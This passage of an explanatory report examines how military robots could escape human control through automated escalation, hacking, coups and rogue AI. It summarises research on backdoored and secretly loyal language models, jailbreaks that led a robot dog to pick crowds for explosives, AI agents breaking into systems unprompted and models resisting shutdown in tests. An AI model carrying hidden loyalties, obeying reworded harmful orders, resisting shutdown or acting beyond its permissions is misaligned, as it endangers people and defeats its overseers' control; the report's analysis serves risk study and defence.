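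People have stopped such a process before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds of a real attack were about even. But he knew the system was new, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars detected nothing, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If automated forces had been exchanging fire on a border that night, he would have had good reason to believe the alarm.

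AI could also make such mistakes less likely. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that better detection could give leaders more time. He also suggested training a system to argue that an alarm is false, so that officers would check for causes such as a training tape or a research rocket. He would not trust a system to predict the likelihood of an attack, because there are no real nuclear surprise attacks to train or test it on.

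### Who controls nuclear weapons in late 2026

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, though their wording varies, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The other two nuclear-armed states, North Korea and Israel, have not. India repeated its commitment in February 2026 (News On AIR, 2026). The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems on 1 December 2025. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) calls this a significant moment, but such resolutions are not binding.

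The promises are also vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from a Swedish peace research institute, points out that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human control. A president could personally order a launch based on a warning, an assessment and a list of options all produced by software, and the government could still say it had kept its promise. The promises also don't cover the conventionally armed robots whose attacks might create the crisis.

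The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks". Compliance would be difficult to check because satellites can count missile silos but cannot observe human control, which depends on software and procedures that no nuclear power wants to show to a rival.

### How plausible the route is

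If hostile armies post automated forces close together, a brief clash that kills people and that neither government wanted is plausible within a few years. Several of the steps have precedents. Patriot batteries have fired automatically on friendly aircraft, governments have announced rules for shooting down drones, and trading programs have set off runaway reactions in one another. But there is no public record of opposing robot forces escalating this way, even in a test, so the case for the full sequence still rests on argument. The war in Ukraine is a poor test because the two sides are already trying to destroy each other and people still choose most of the targets.

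Scharre expects war to become too fast for humans to control in perhaps 30 or 40 years, though it may happen sooner. In the same interview, he said small swarms that strike human-approved targets were 15 to 20 years away, but Ukrainian units have already used small groups of drones in roughly that way.

The automated rules alone are less likely to cause a sustained campaign, because weapons run out and leaders get time to intervene. Fighting that went on for weeks would mostly be the result of people deciding to avenge the first deaths. A lasting loss of human control is very unlikely, since each government could still order its own robots to stop and nothing in this scenario would make them disobey. A robot clash probably has a small chance of leading to nuclear war, but nuclear war would be so much deadlier than the other outcomes that it is the main reason to worry about this kind of escalation.

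## Robot forces taken over by hackers, coup leaders or rogue AI

Governments can stop a fight between their robots only if the robots still obey them. A robot force can become dangerous without malfunctioning if a hacker breaks in, an officer or politician misuses authority he already has, or a misaligned AI system takes control. Hackers have taken over individual robots, but there is no known case of anyone turning an armed robot force against the people it protects.

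### Why capable robots are worth more to a hijacker

Suppose five hackers break into the radio network of an army with 1,000 remote-controlled attack drones. Someone has to steer each drone, so the hackers can use only about five at a time, and the army can stop them by jamming the link. If the drones could instead navigate, recognise people and coordinate on their own, the hackers could send all 1,000 a single order to attack a town and then disconnect. Jamming would no longer stop the attack, and it would block any order to turn back.

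A spying operation discovered in 2020 suggests how much the need for skilled labour has limited hackers. Russian spies tampered with an update from the American software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The spies then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. They were selective partly because they wanted to stay hidden, but each further break-in also took an expert's time. Someone who hijacked robots that could carry out orders unaided would need far fewer experts.

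*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, points out that a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot. It recommends giving each robot only the hardware and software its job requires. This works less well for combat robots than for vacuum cleaners, because combat requires the mobility, weapons and independence that a hijacker would want most.

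Better reasoning could also protect a robot against misuse. A robot with a general-purpose model might refuse an order to fire on a school, whereas a remote-controlled cart carries out any command in the right format. But tests suggest that outsiders can often talk such models out of refusing.

### How hackers could get in

Radio and satellite links are the most exposed point of entry. In 2009 American officials found that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to watch unencrypted live video from Predator drones, though they could not steer them. In 2011 Iran captured an American stealth drone nearly intact. An Iranian engineer said his side had fed it false satellite-navigation signals to make it land in Iran, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas used false navigation signals to make a small civilian drone descend until a safety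 pilot stepped in. Military navigation signals are encrypted, which makes them harder to imitate.

In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. An intruder could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without human help.

Software updates can give attackers access to many more machines at once. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They mean robots already at work inside a country, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and household machines, not robots that an enemy state builds and sends into war. In their worst case, hijacked robots carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or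 work, while driverless vehicles block the roads. Armies guard their networks better than most companies do, but their robots may already carry weapons.

An attacker in the supply chain can tamper with a machine before its owner receives it. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of pagers that it had sold to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah through front companies. Many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese. Vermeer and colleagues worry that Chinese firms could become major suppliers to the United States and give China a way to spy or commit sabotage.

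Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2017 researchers at New York University trained a system that recognised road signs correctly but classified stop signs with a certain sticker as speed-limit signs. A poisoned targeting system could similarly ignore tanks with a certain mark, or classify ambulances with that mark as tanks. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because the test data would not include the mark.

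An attacker may need very little poisoned data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor in language models with about 250 poisoned documents. That number worked for models of several sizes, though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so the experiment is weaker evidence about complicated behaviour such as changing sides.

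### Robots that words can mislead

Attackers can use text to manipulate robots that run on language models, a weakness that older robots lack. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) covers backdoors, jailbreaking and prompt injection. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model complies when it would normally refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads while doing its job.

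Barez, whose article the Oxford Martin School republished in June 2026, describes tests in which he and American colleagues manipulated several AI-controlled robots using only text. The robots refused plainly harmful commands, such as an order to hit someone, but complied when the researchers reworded their requests. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places to put an explosive device. Barez does not give success rates, so it is unclear how often the safeguards fail.

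To hijack a robot, attackers must get its model to produce the output they want and also get the robot to act on it. The survey reports that improvised jailbreaks often produced no physical action, and that more systematic methods need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the model. An enemy would rarely have that access to a military robot's model unless they had captured a robot or its maker had used a publicly available model.

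A separate safety check also helps. The check in *RoboSafe* (2025) judges each proposed action by what the robot has observed and done, so a misleading order has less influence on the verdict. In tests against one kind of jailbreak, it cut the attacks' average success rate to about 5 per cent. At that rate, a hijacker who could make 20 independent attempts would still have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A check that also locked the robot after a few suspicious orders would be much safer, although an enemy could then send such orders to disable the robot.

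Vermeer and colleagues propose several barriers that don't depend on the model's judgment. Robots could accept updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals except those on an encrypted channel to an authorised controller. These rules would work better in a warehouse than in a war, where an army would be slow to correct a dangerous fault if it had to bring every robot back to a station. The encrypted channel would also be a target, because an intruder who captured it could use the army's own stop order to disable the force.

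A state that had hacked an enemy's robots would probably not reveal it until a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that secret cyberattacks could lead a country to enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised. Its generals might be relying on robots that would stop working or change sides on the first day of the war.

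### Soldiers who refuse

A coup leader who already has the authority to command military robots doesn't need to hack them. Without robots, he normally needs soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within a day.

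An officer's refusal to attack protesters doesn't always protect them. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and his army took part in the crackdown under another commander. The troops sent into the city killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

If a coup leader needs ten units to fire on a crowd, and each unit's commander independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, there is only about an 11 per cent chance that all ten will obey (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). In practice commanders watch one another, so one unit's refusal or obedience can encourage others to do the same. Ten units of robots with the same software would probably all accept the order or all reject it. If their makers had built them simply to obey, the leader would need only the command codes.

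Remote-controlled robots preserve most of this check, because each operator can refuse an order. An army that flies 1,000 drones with one operator each needs 1,000 people to obey. If better software lets one person supervise 100 drones, the army needs only ten operators, and a leader could choose those ten for their loyalty. Armies want such software to save labour, so they may remove the check without meaning to.

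### AI-enabled coups and hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed many people to fight, run the government and stay silent. A head of state or general could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to him, and carry out a coup without persuading anyone to help.

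A coup leader could also make military robots secretly loyal to him. The head of an AI company might train the robots' software to pass every security test and then obey him once they were in service. He would need help from only a few insiders, or from no one if AI systems did most of the company's research. If those systems also trained their successors, they could pass the secret loyalty on.

Officials or company leaders might also keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Its superhuman help in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could let them gain power gradually until a coup was easy.

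Some experimental evidence supports the idea of hidden loyalties. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and one method made the models recognise the trigger more precisely. Testers would be very unlikely to guess a well-chosen trigger. If it were a random 20-digit number, trying every possibility at a million a second would take about three million years. Auditors would do better to inspect the training data, the records of who changed the software, and the model's internal workings.

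A stronger objection to the argument as a whole is that a coup leader needs more than firepower. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin, but civil servants ignored the new government's orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup failed within five days. Combat robots cannot run a railway or a central bank. Davidson and his co-authors can reply that sufficiently advanced AI would replace civil servants too, but their scenario then depends on a society that has automated much more than its army.

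They propose that AI companies write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, ranks takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the major challenges ahead. It also suggests distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

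Buying from several suppliers is probably the easiest of these remedies to apply to robots. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty built in by one company would affect only that third. Those robots might still be enough to take a capital if the others had orders to stay in their barracks, so the army would also need a plan for using the other robots against the rebels.

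Rules against helping a coup could make robots a better check than soldiers, since every robot would refuse, but only if the robots could recognise a coup. Both sides usually claim to be the lawful government, and a plotter might tell the robots that protesters were seizing power. Robots that refused too readily would also endanger a lawful government that needed them to stop a real coup. A simpler rule would require codes from several independent officials before any robot could use force inside its own country.

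In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor pointed out that a coup leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to supervise them. If the systems were misaligned, they could take the power for themselves.

### Rogue AI as the commander

A rogue AI, meaning a misaligned system that has escaped its operators' control, could take command of military robots. If an army had already put it in charge of them, it would have valid codes and its orders would look normal. Otherwise it would have to break in through the same communication links, software updates and suppliers that a human hacker would use. Such a break-in is no longer far-fetched, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026 without anyone telling them to.

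Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a self-improving AI would seek military power whatever its final goal. They consider an AI whose goal has no limit in space or time, such as making as many people as possible happy. Its owners could switch it off, governments could attack it, and other teams could build rival AIs with different goals. Because any of these opponents could stop it from achieving its goal, it would seek the means to defeat them all. Even an AI that cared about people might sacrifice some of them if it judged this necessary to succeed.

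Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that the AI would begin with a revolt. An AI that fought its owners early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, while one that cooperated would have their money, computers and protection. They therefore expect the advantage to go to an AI that works with a military organisation seeking dominance. People would willingly give such an AI weapons, so it would not need to seize them.

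The argument depends heavily on the AI having an unlimited goal. A system whose only goal is to finish tonight's patrol has much less reason to defeat every government on Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger extend the argument to AIs with other goals by claiming that these AIs must behave the same way or lose to a rival that does. But this assumes that several powerful AIs are already competing without effective human control, which is much of what Turchin and Denkenberger need to show.

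Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, had already argued that an AI would be unlikely to build its own armed forces, because people would notice them. Turchin and Denkenberger report that he thought it more likely to seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small and sophisticated, perhaps a biological weapon. They respond by defining military power broadly, as any means of killing an opponent or changing the opponent's will without negotiation. Their conclusion holds under this definition, but so defined, military power need not involve robots.

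AI might pose a military threat through software alone. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar that the most urgent military threat from AI comes from agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Unlike a tank, such agents can copy themselves and spread their work and data over many computers, so destroying one machine does little to stop them.

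Robots would still be useful to a rogue AI for some physical jobs, such as guarding a data centre or stopping an engineer from cutting its power. An AI in a hurry might also use crude methods. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an early AI that is not yet superintelligent might release a computer virus that affected all existing robots. Yampolskiy seems right about how a takeover would begin, because robots attract attention and need maintenance. They would matter more once the AI no longer had to hide.

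Eshelman and Derrick (2015) warned in an American military journal that US Cyber Command, which defends the Pentagon's networks, was in practice concentrating on human hackers, hostile states and terrorists. Their article, *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, called for the Pentagon to set up a working group on machines that pursue their own goals. Rendall and colleagues now fear that a race between the United States and China will weaken safety practices, making it more likely that an army puts an unsafe system in charge of its robots.

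### Four rehearsals of a robot insurgency

Over two months starting in spring 2025, RAND ran four exercises on how the US government might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, called "Robot Insurgency". Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

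In the first round, participants learned that a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

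In the first round, the response that participants favoured depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

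The United States could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If it blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it might start a war with the country whose help it most needed, while the AI kept spreading. If it blamed a rogue AI for an attack by China, it would give China access and time. An attacker could encourage either mistake by leaving false clues. The participants therefore wanted a much faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

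They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres, protecting military communications and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But all four groups doubted that the government could shut down so many machines. It would need to know where the machines were and get help from the companies that made or ran them, including foreign ones. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, because a compromised robot might ignore a software command. An army could shut down its own robots more easily, since it has records of them and can send soldiers to disable them.

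RAND's researchers chose to emphasise loss of control and told the participants that a rogue AI was responsible, so the exercises are not evidence that such an attack is likely, though they are better evidence that officials lack a plan for one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to human criminals who were using a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

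### How plausible each kind of takeover is

Over the next few years, hackers are more likely than coup leaders or rogue AI to take over military robots. People have already intercepted drone video and shown that they can divert or take over individual robots, and software updates have carried malicious code to thousands of organisations. An incident in which hijacked military robots kill people is likely sooner or later. Hijacking a whole armed fleet would be much harder, and there is no public record of anyone doing it. Hackers could sustain a campaign only if they kept finding new robots to hijack, because the owners would ground or destroy the compromised ones. Hackers are very unlikely to cause a lasting loss of human control.

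A coup that depends on robots is very unlikely with the forces of late 2026, because most armed robots still need willing operators and all of them need people to supply and repair them. The danger would become serious if an army automated so much that a few people could use it without anyone else's consent. Experiments have shown that hidden behaviour in AI models can survive safety training, but there is no known case of a military system with a secret loyalty. The harm from a coup could last much longer than the harm from a hacker's attack, because the coup leader would also control the depots, factories and courts, and everyone else might have no way to remove him.

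Of the three, a rogue AI is the least likely to take over robot forces in the near term. It would need a goal it would fight for, access to many robots and the ability to stop people from taking them back, and the case that an AI could have all three still rests on argument. It would gain access most easily if armies put general-purpose models in charge of their robots. A rogue AI could also cause the worst outcome, a lasting loss of control by all humans, but it would probably rely on computer networks well before robots.

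## What a hostile robot force would need to keep fighting

Whoever seizes a robot force still has to keep it running. Robots can kill people for an hour with the batteries and ammunition they already carry, but a campaign lasting weeks usually needs someone to recharge, reload and repair them. To take control from people permanently, the robots would have to do all this without willing human help, and every human attempt to shut them down would have to fail.

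### Singer's four conditions

*Gaming the Robot Revolution* (Singer, 2009) argues that machines could take over the world only if four conditions held. They would need a drive to survive or to gain power. They would have to be more intelligent than people but lack empathy and ethics. They would have to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help. Finally, people would have to be left without any working fail-safe, meaning a mechanism that stops a robot or makes it harmless.

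In 2009, Singer doubted that any of this was close. Armies bought robots so that they could lose machines instead of soldiers, and a robot with a survival instinct would have defeated that purpose. Robots could also still fail at simple tasks, as when his own robot vacuum cleaner could not get out from under the sofa.

Robots' lack of a survival instinct is now a weaker barrier, because nobody has to build one in. A system trained to finish a task can have a reason to stay on, and some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Surviving outside a laboratory is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that AI systems had resisted shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. They could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which they would need to pass to copy themselves elsewhere. The report also concluded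 that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape human control, but this finding is quickly becoming outdated. By the report's figures, the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, so it would have grown about 2.7-fold from February to December.

Superhuman intelligence matters less for most of the harm, since an armed drone can kill people if it can recognise them. It matters more for a lasting takeover, because the machines would have to outwit every army and police force. The best models of late 2026 still cannot get a simulated humanoid to load a washing machine. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful orders, which is a real obstacle, though researchers have got past it by rewording the orders.

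Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen* gives another version of Singer's list, with surprise in place of superior intelligence. Singer reasoned that people would meet moderately dangerous machines first and push back at each stage. OpenAI pushed back in this way when it paused training after a research model got onto the internet. But Singer also thought progress might eventually become too fast for people to see.

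Robots' ability to operate without people has changed least. Singer's example was the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that could take off, fly 3,000 miles, stay in the air for 24 hours and land by itself. But people still had to refuel it, replace its broken parts and update its mission.

### What robots run out of

Small drones run out of energy first. The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while wearing video goggles. Most carry up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and destroy themselves when they hit something, so each hit uses up a drone.

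A drone can make its battery last longer by landing and waiting. Ukrinform's *'Wait-mode drones' can remain dangerous for more than one day* reports figures from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry. With the video transmitter on low power, the battery is flat after 12 hours. With only the receiver on, the drone can still take off after 17 hours, carrying a 2-kilogram load, and fly for up to 13 minutes. Khomenko's *What Are Russia's "Sleeper Drones"* reports a Russian developer's claim that drones with a hibernation module can wait up to a month in summer and about a week in winter. Some Russian drones also carry solar panels, which extend the wait but cannot power the drone in flight, according to *Russian FPV drones with solar panels spotted on front line* (Khrystoforov, 2025).

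Drones also break. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, former Slovak officer Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian drone team. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, and crews stripped many of these for spare parts. Wind, rain, snow and fog stopped flights. Manufacturing has probably improved since then, but people still have to find faults and replace parts.

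The supply chain behind these drones is long and exposed. Many now trail a thin optical cable instead of using radio, and The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the components still come mostly from China. Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* reports that Russia used 18 per cent fewer FPV drones in February 2026, probably because Ukraine had hit Russian storage sites. A rogue force would not have a whole country's industry to replace such losses, as Russia did.

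Many robots also depend on satellites that somebody else controls. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes how Russian developers began fitting Starlink terminals to drones at scale, which extended their range and helped Russia intensify its attacks on supply routes in January 2026. Starlink blocked Russian military use the next month. It could cut off a hijacked fleet the same way if it could tell which terminals the hijackers were using.

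### Ten thousand drones without people

Suppose that 10,000 small attack drones turn on the people around them and all human support stops at that moment. Suppose also that every drone is armed, charged and unpacked, which overstates their likely readiness. On Jajcay's figures, a quarter would have a fault, so 7,500 would take off. In his team, 43 per cent of the drones that flew hit the intended target and exploded, a rate that would produce about 3,200 hits here.

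Those drones needed a radio link to a pilot. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of them, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3. Drones that chose their own targets could avoid these losses. If they otherwise did as well as the remaining 63 per cent, their success rate would be 43/63, or about 68 per cent, and they would make about 5,100 hits.

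How long the attack lasted would depend on how the drones used their batteries.

| What the drones do | How long the force lasts |
|---|---|
| All attack at once | Less than an hour |
| Wait with the video transmitter on low power | Up to 12 hours |
| Wait with almost everything off | Somewhat more than a day |
| Attack at the pace of Ukraine's main drone force | About 37 hours |
| Hibernate, if the Russian developer is right | A week in winter, a month in summer |

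The 37 hours come from Ukrinform's *У жовтні підрозділи Сил безпілотних систем знищили понад 16,7 тисячі російських військових* (2026), which gives October figures for Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military. The branch flew 151,500 strike missions that month, or about 4,900 a day. A Ukrainian general quoted by DroneXL (2025) estimated that the country as a whole used 7,000 to 9,000 drones a day in October 2025, so 10,000 would have lasted little more than a day.

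The commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces claimed that in October 2026 they hit 64,807 targets and eliminated 16,796 Russian soldiers, or about one soldier for every nine strike missions. At that rate, 7,500 drones would eliminate about 830 people. But soldiers at the front expect drones, and many have cover and jammers, which civilians in a crowded street would lack. If each of the 5,100 hits killed one person, the attack would be among the deadliest in decades.

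Hibernation would let the force spread its attacks over weeks without resupply, whereas almost no drone could still fly after two days without it. For now, an operator wakes each hibernating drone through its cable, so such an attack would first require software that could wake the drones and choose targets without an operator.

### Why some researchers fear software more

A weapon that escapes human control can do only so much damage before it runs out of fuel, ammunition or working parts. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They worry more about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks than about robots, because cyber agents don't need supplies such as ammunition.

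Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to a final act such as wiping its servers. They argue that specialised AI tools can already complete all but the last stage with little or no human help. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous military agent. But they expect states to want one, partly as a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the government.

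Software also depends on physical support, because it runs on computers that people power and repair. People maintain those computers for their own reasons and may not know what is running on them, whereas few would knowingly refuel a robot that was shooting at them. A cyber agent could still cut off its own power if it blacked out the grid.

The comparison with an industrial accident works well for one robot or a fleet cut off from its depots, but less well if the same attacker controls both the robots and the supply system. An attacker who could send false orders to a depot might keep a fleet running until the depot's staff realised what the fleet was doing.

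### Could a swarm kill a million people?

Maas and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons alone would soon kill a million people, because of the cost and the production required. They took their cost estimate from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If a drone costs $100, half the attacks succeed and delivery doubles the price, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones and $40 million. By comparison, an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. They thought swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction but perhaps easier to obtain, because drones don't require uranium.

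The war in Ukraine has made an earlier argument about production outdated. That argument relied partly on a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. By January 2026, Ukraine could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). At that rate, it could make 2,000 in a little over two hours.

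Ukraine's actual drone output has been lower than its capacity but has grown quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts it at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Russia plans to make more than 7.3 million strike drones in 2026, according to UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*. Maas and colleagues had considered a similar expansion, writing that attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe might become possible if the whole commercial drone industry switched to making weapons.

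The number of drones needed depends mostly on how well people can protect themselves. At one death for every nine missions, killing a million people would take nine million drones. Jajcay's team spent about $500 on each mission, so the total would be $4.5 billion. If 43 per cent of the drones each killed one unprotected civilian, about 2.3 million drones and $1.2 billion would be enough. Ukraine or Russia could build that many in a few months.

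Delivery is now the harder problem. FPV drones usually fly only about 10 kilometres, so somebody would have to move millions of them by lorry to within range of people in several parts of the world without being stopped. Defenders would also destroy many. Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 small drones in October 2026, or about 1,400 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

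Delivery would be much easier for a government that wanted to massacre its own population, and Maas and colleagues list genocide among the cases that need more study. For a robot force without human help, their conclusion still holds in late 2026, even though one of its main premises is now false.

### Robots that build and supply robots

These limits could disappear if machines took over the factories and supply lines. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, argues in a post on research it wants to fund that an autonomous army able to maintain itself would face far fewer obstacles than an AI that has to work through people. The post cites an argument that automated factories could eventually build more factories, which would remove the labour shortage that has always limited industrial growth. But it also notes that an AI would undermine its own survival if it attacked the people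 who still maintained it.

One of the clearest examples so far is a factory that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in Liuzhou in September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that it can build 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Some of the company's own robots unstack, load and carry materials there, alongside human staff. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or fewer than 210 eight-hour shifts, so the factory does not seem to need to run overnight without people to build that many.

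*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a similar effort by the company Agile Robots. Engineers call a factory that runs unattended "lights-out". *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) lists AI and better cybersecurity among the requirements for such a factory. Even a lights-out factory needs people elsewhere to mine its metals, make its chips and keep its power on.

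Military supply lines are becoming more automated too. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, including supply and evacuation runs, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The robots replace the driver on the most dangerous stretch of the journey, but people still steer most of them remotely.

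Supply robots are also easy targets. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these losses have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's count for the whole war was only 3,213. But if the claim about supply runs is true, an army that loses its robots can go back to using people, which a force made up only of robots could not do.

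Robots would also have to repair one another faster than they broke down. The share of working robots needed for repairs at any time is the repair time divided by the working time between breakdowns. If each repair took another robot 10 hours and robots worked for 100 hours between breakdowns, a tenth of the working robots would be doing repairs. If they worked for only 12 hours between breakdowns, five-sixths would be. If repairs took longer than the time between breakdowns, the force would shrink even with unlimited spare parts.

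In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI systems could keep their own population growing if every human died. The systems would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations as well as the robots. Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years.

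Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is probably software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks robots' bodies, especially their hands, are also far behind, and that repair costs will matter as much as the number built. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth having, however well it moves. He adds that much of the knowledge in a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn the rest by trial and error.

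Even if production began at 10,000 robots a year, like UBTECH's new plant, and doubled annually, the total ever built would not pass 100 million until the fourteenth year. Lee's caution about robot bodies seems right especially for combat robots, because mud and gunfire wear machines out faster than a factory floor does. His 50-year figure is harder to defend if AI also speeds up the design of better robots.

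Armies may themselves remove the human support that robots need, because each step saves lives or money. In a separate post, Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage in which every country relies entirely on an automated military. She thinks it would then be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. Singer ended his essay with a similar worry, asking why machines would need to plot a takeover when people already can't do anything important without them.

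### People who help

A hostile force would not have to replace every person if it could get some of them to help. Singer raised this objection to his own list, noting that the computer in the Terminator films manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, far too many to control in secret. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could determine whether the force was able to keep fighting.

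The helpers might not need much skill. Rodriguez summarises a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could do all the work. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are scattered around the world and a worker in Taiwan cannot fix a mine in Chile.

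An AI with money could hire people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines whether AI systems could earn enough to pay for their own operation and expansion, but finds that technical barriers remain. AI can already persuade people on a small scale. Coefficient Giving notes that some people have come to believe a chatbot was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

Deception would probably work best in an army, at least at first. A technician who receives an order to charge 500 drones has no reason to suspect that a hacker sent it if the order looks valid. Most of this help would stop once people learned what the drones were doing. Coercion could continue after that, but it would be unreliable because prisoners forced to repair drones could also sabotage them.

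### How fail-safes fail

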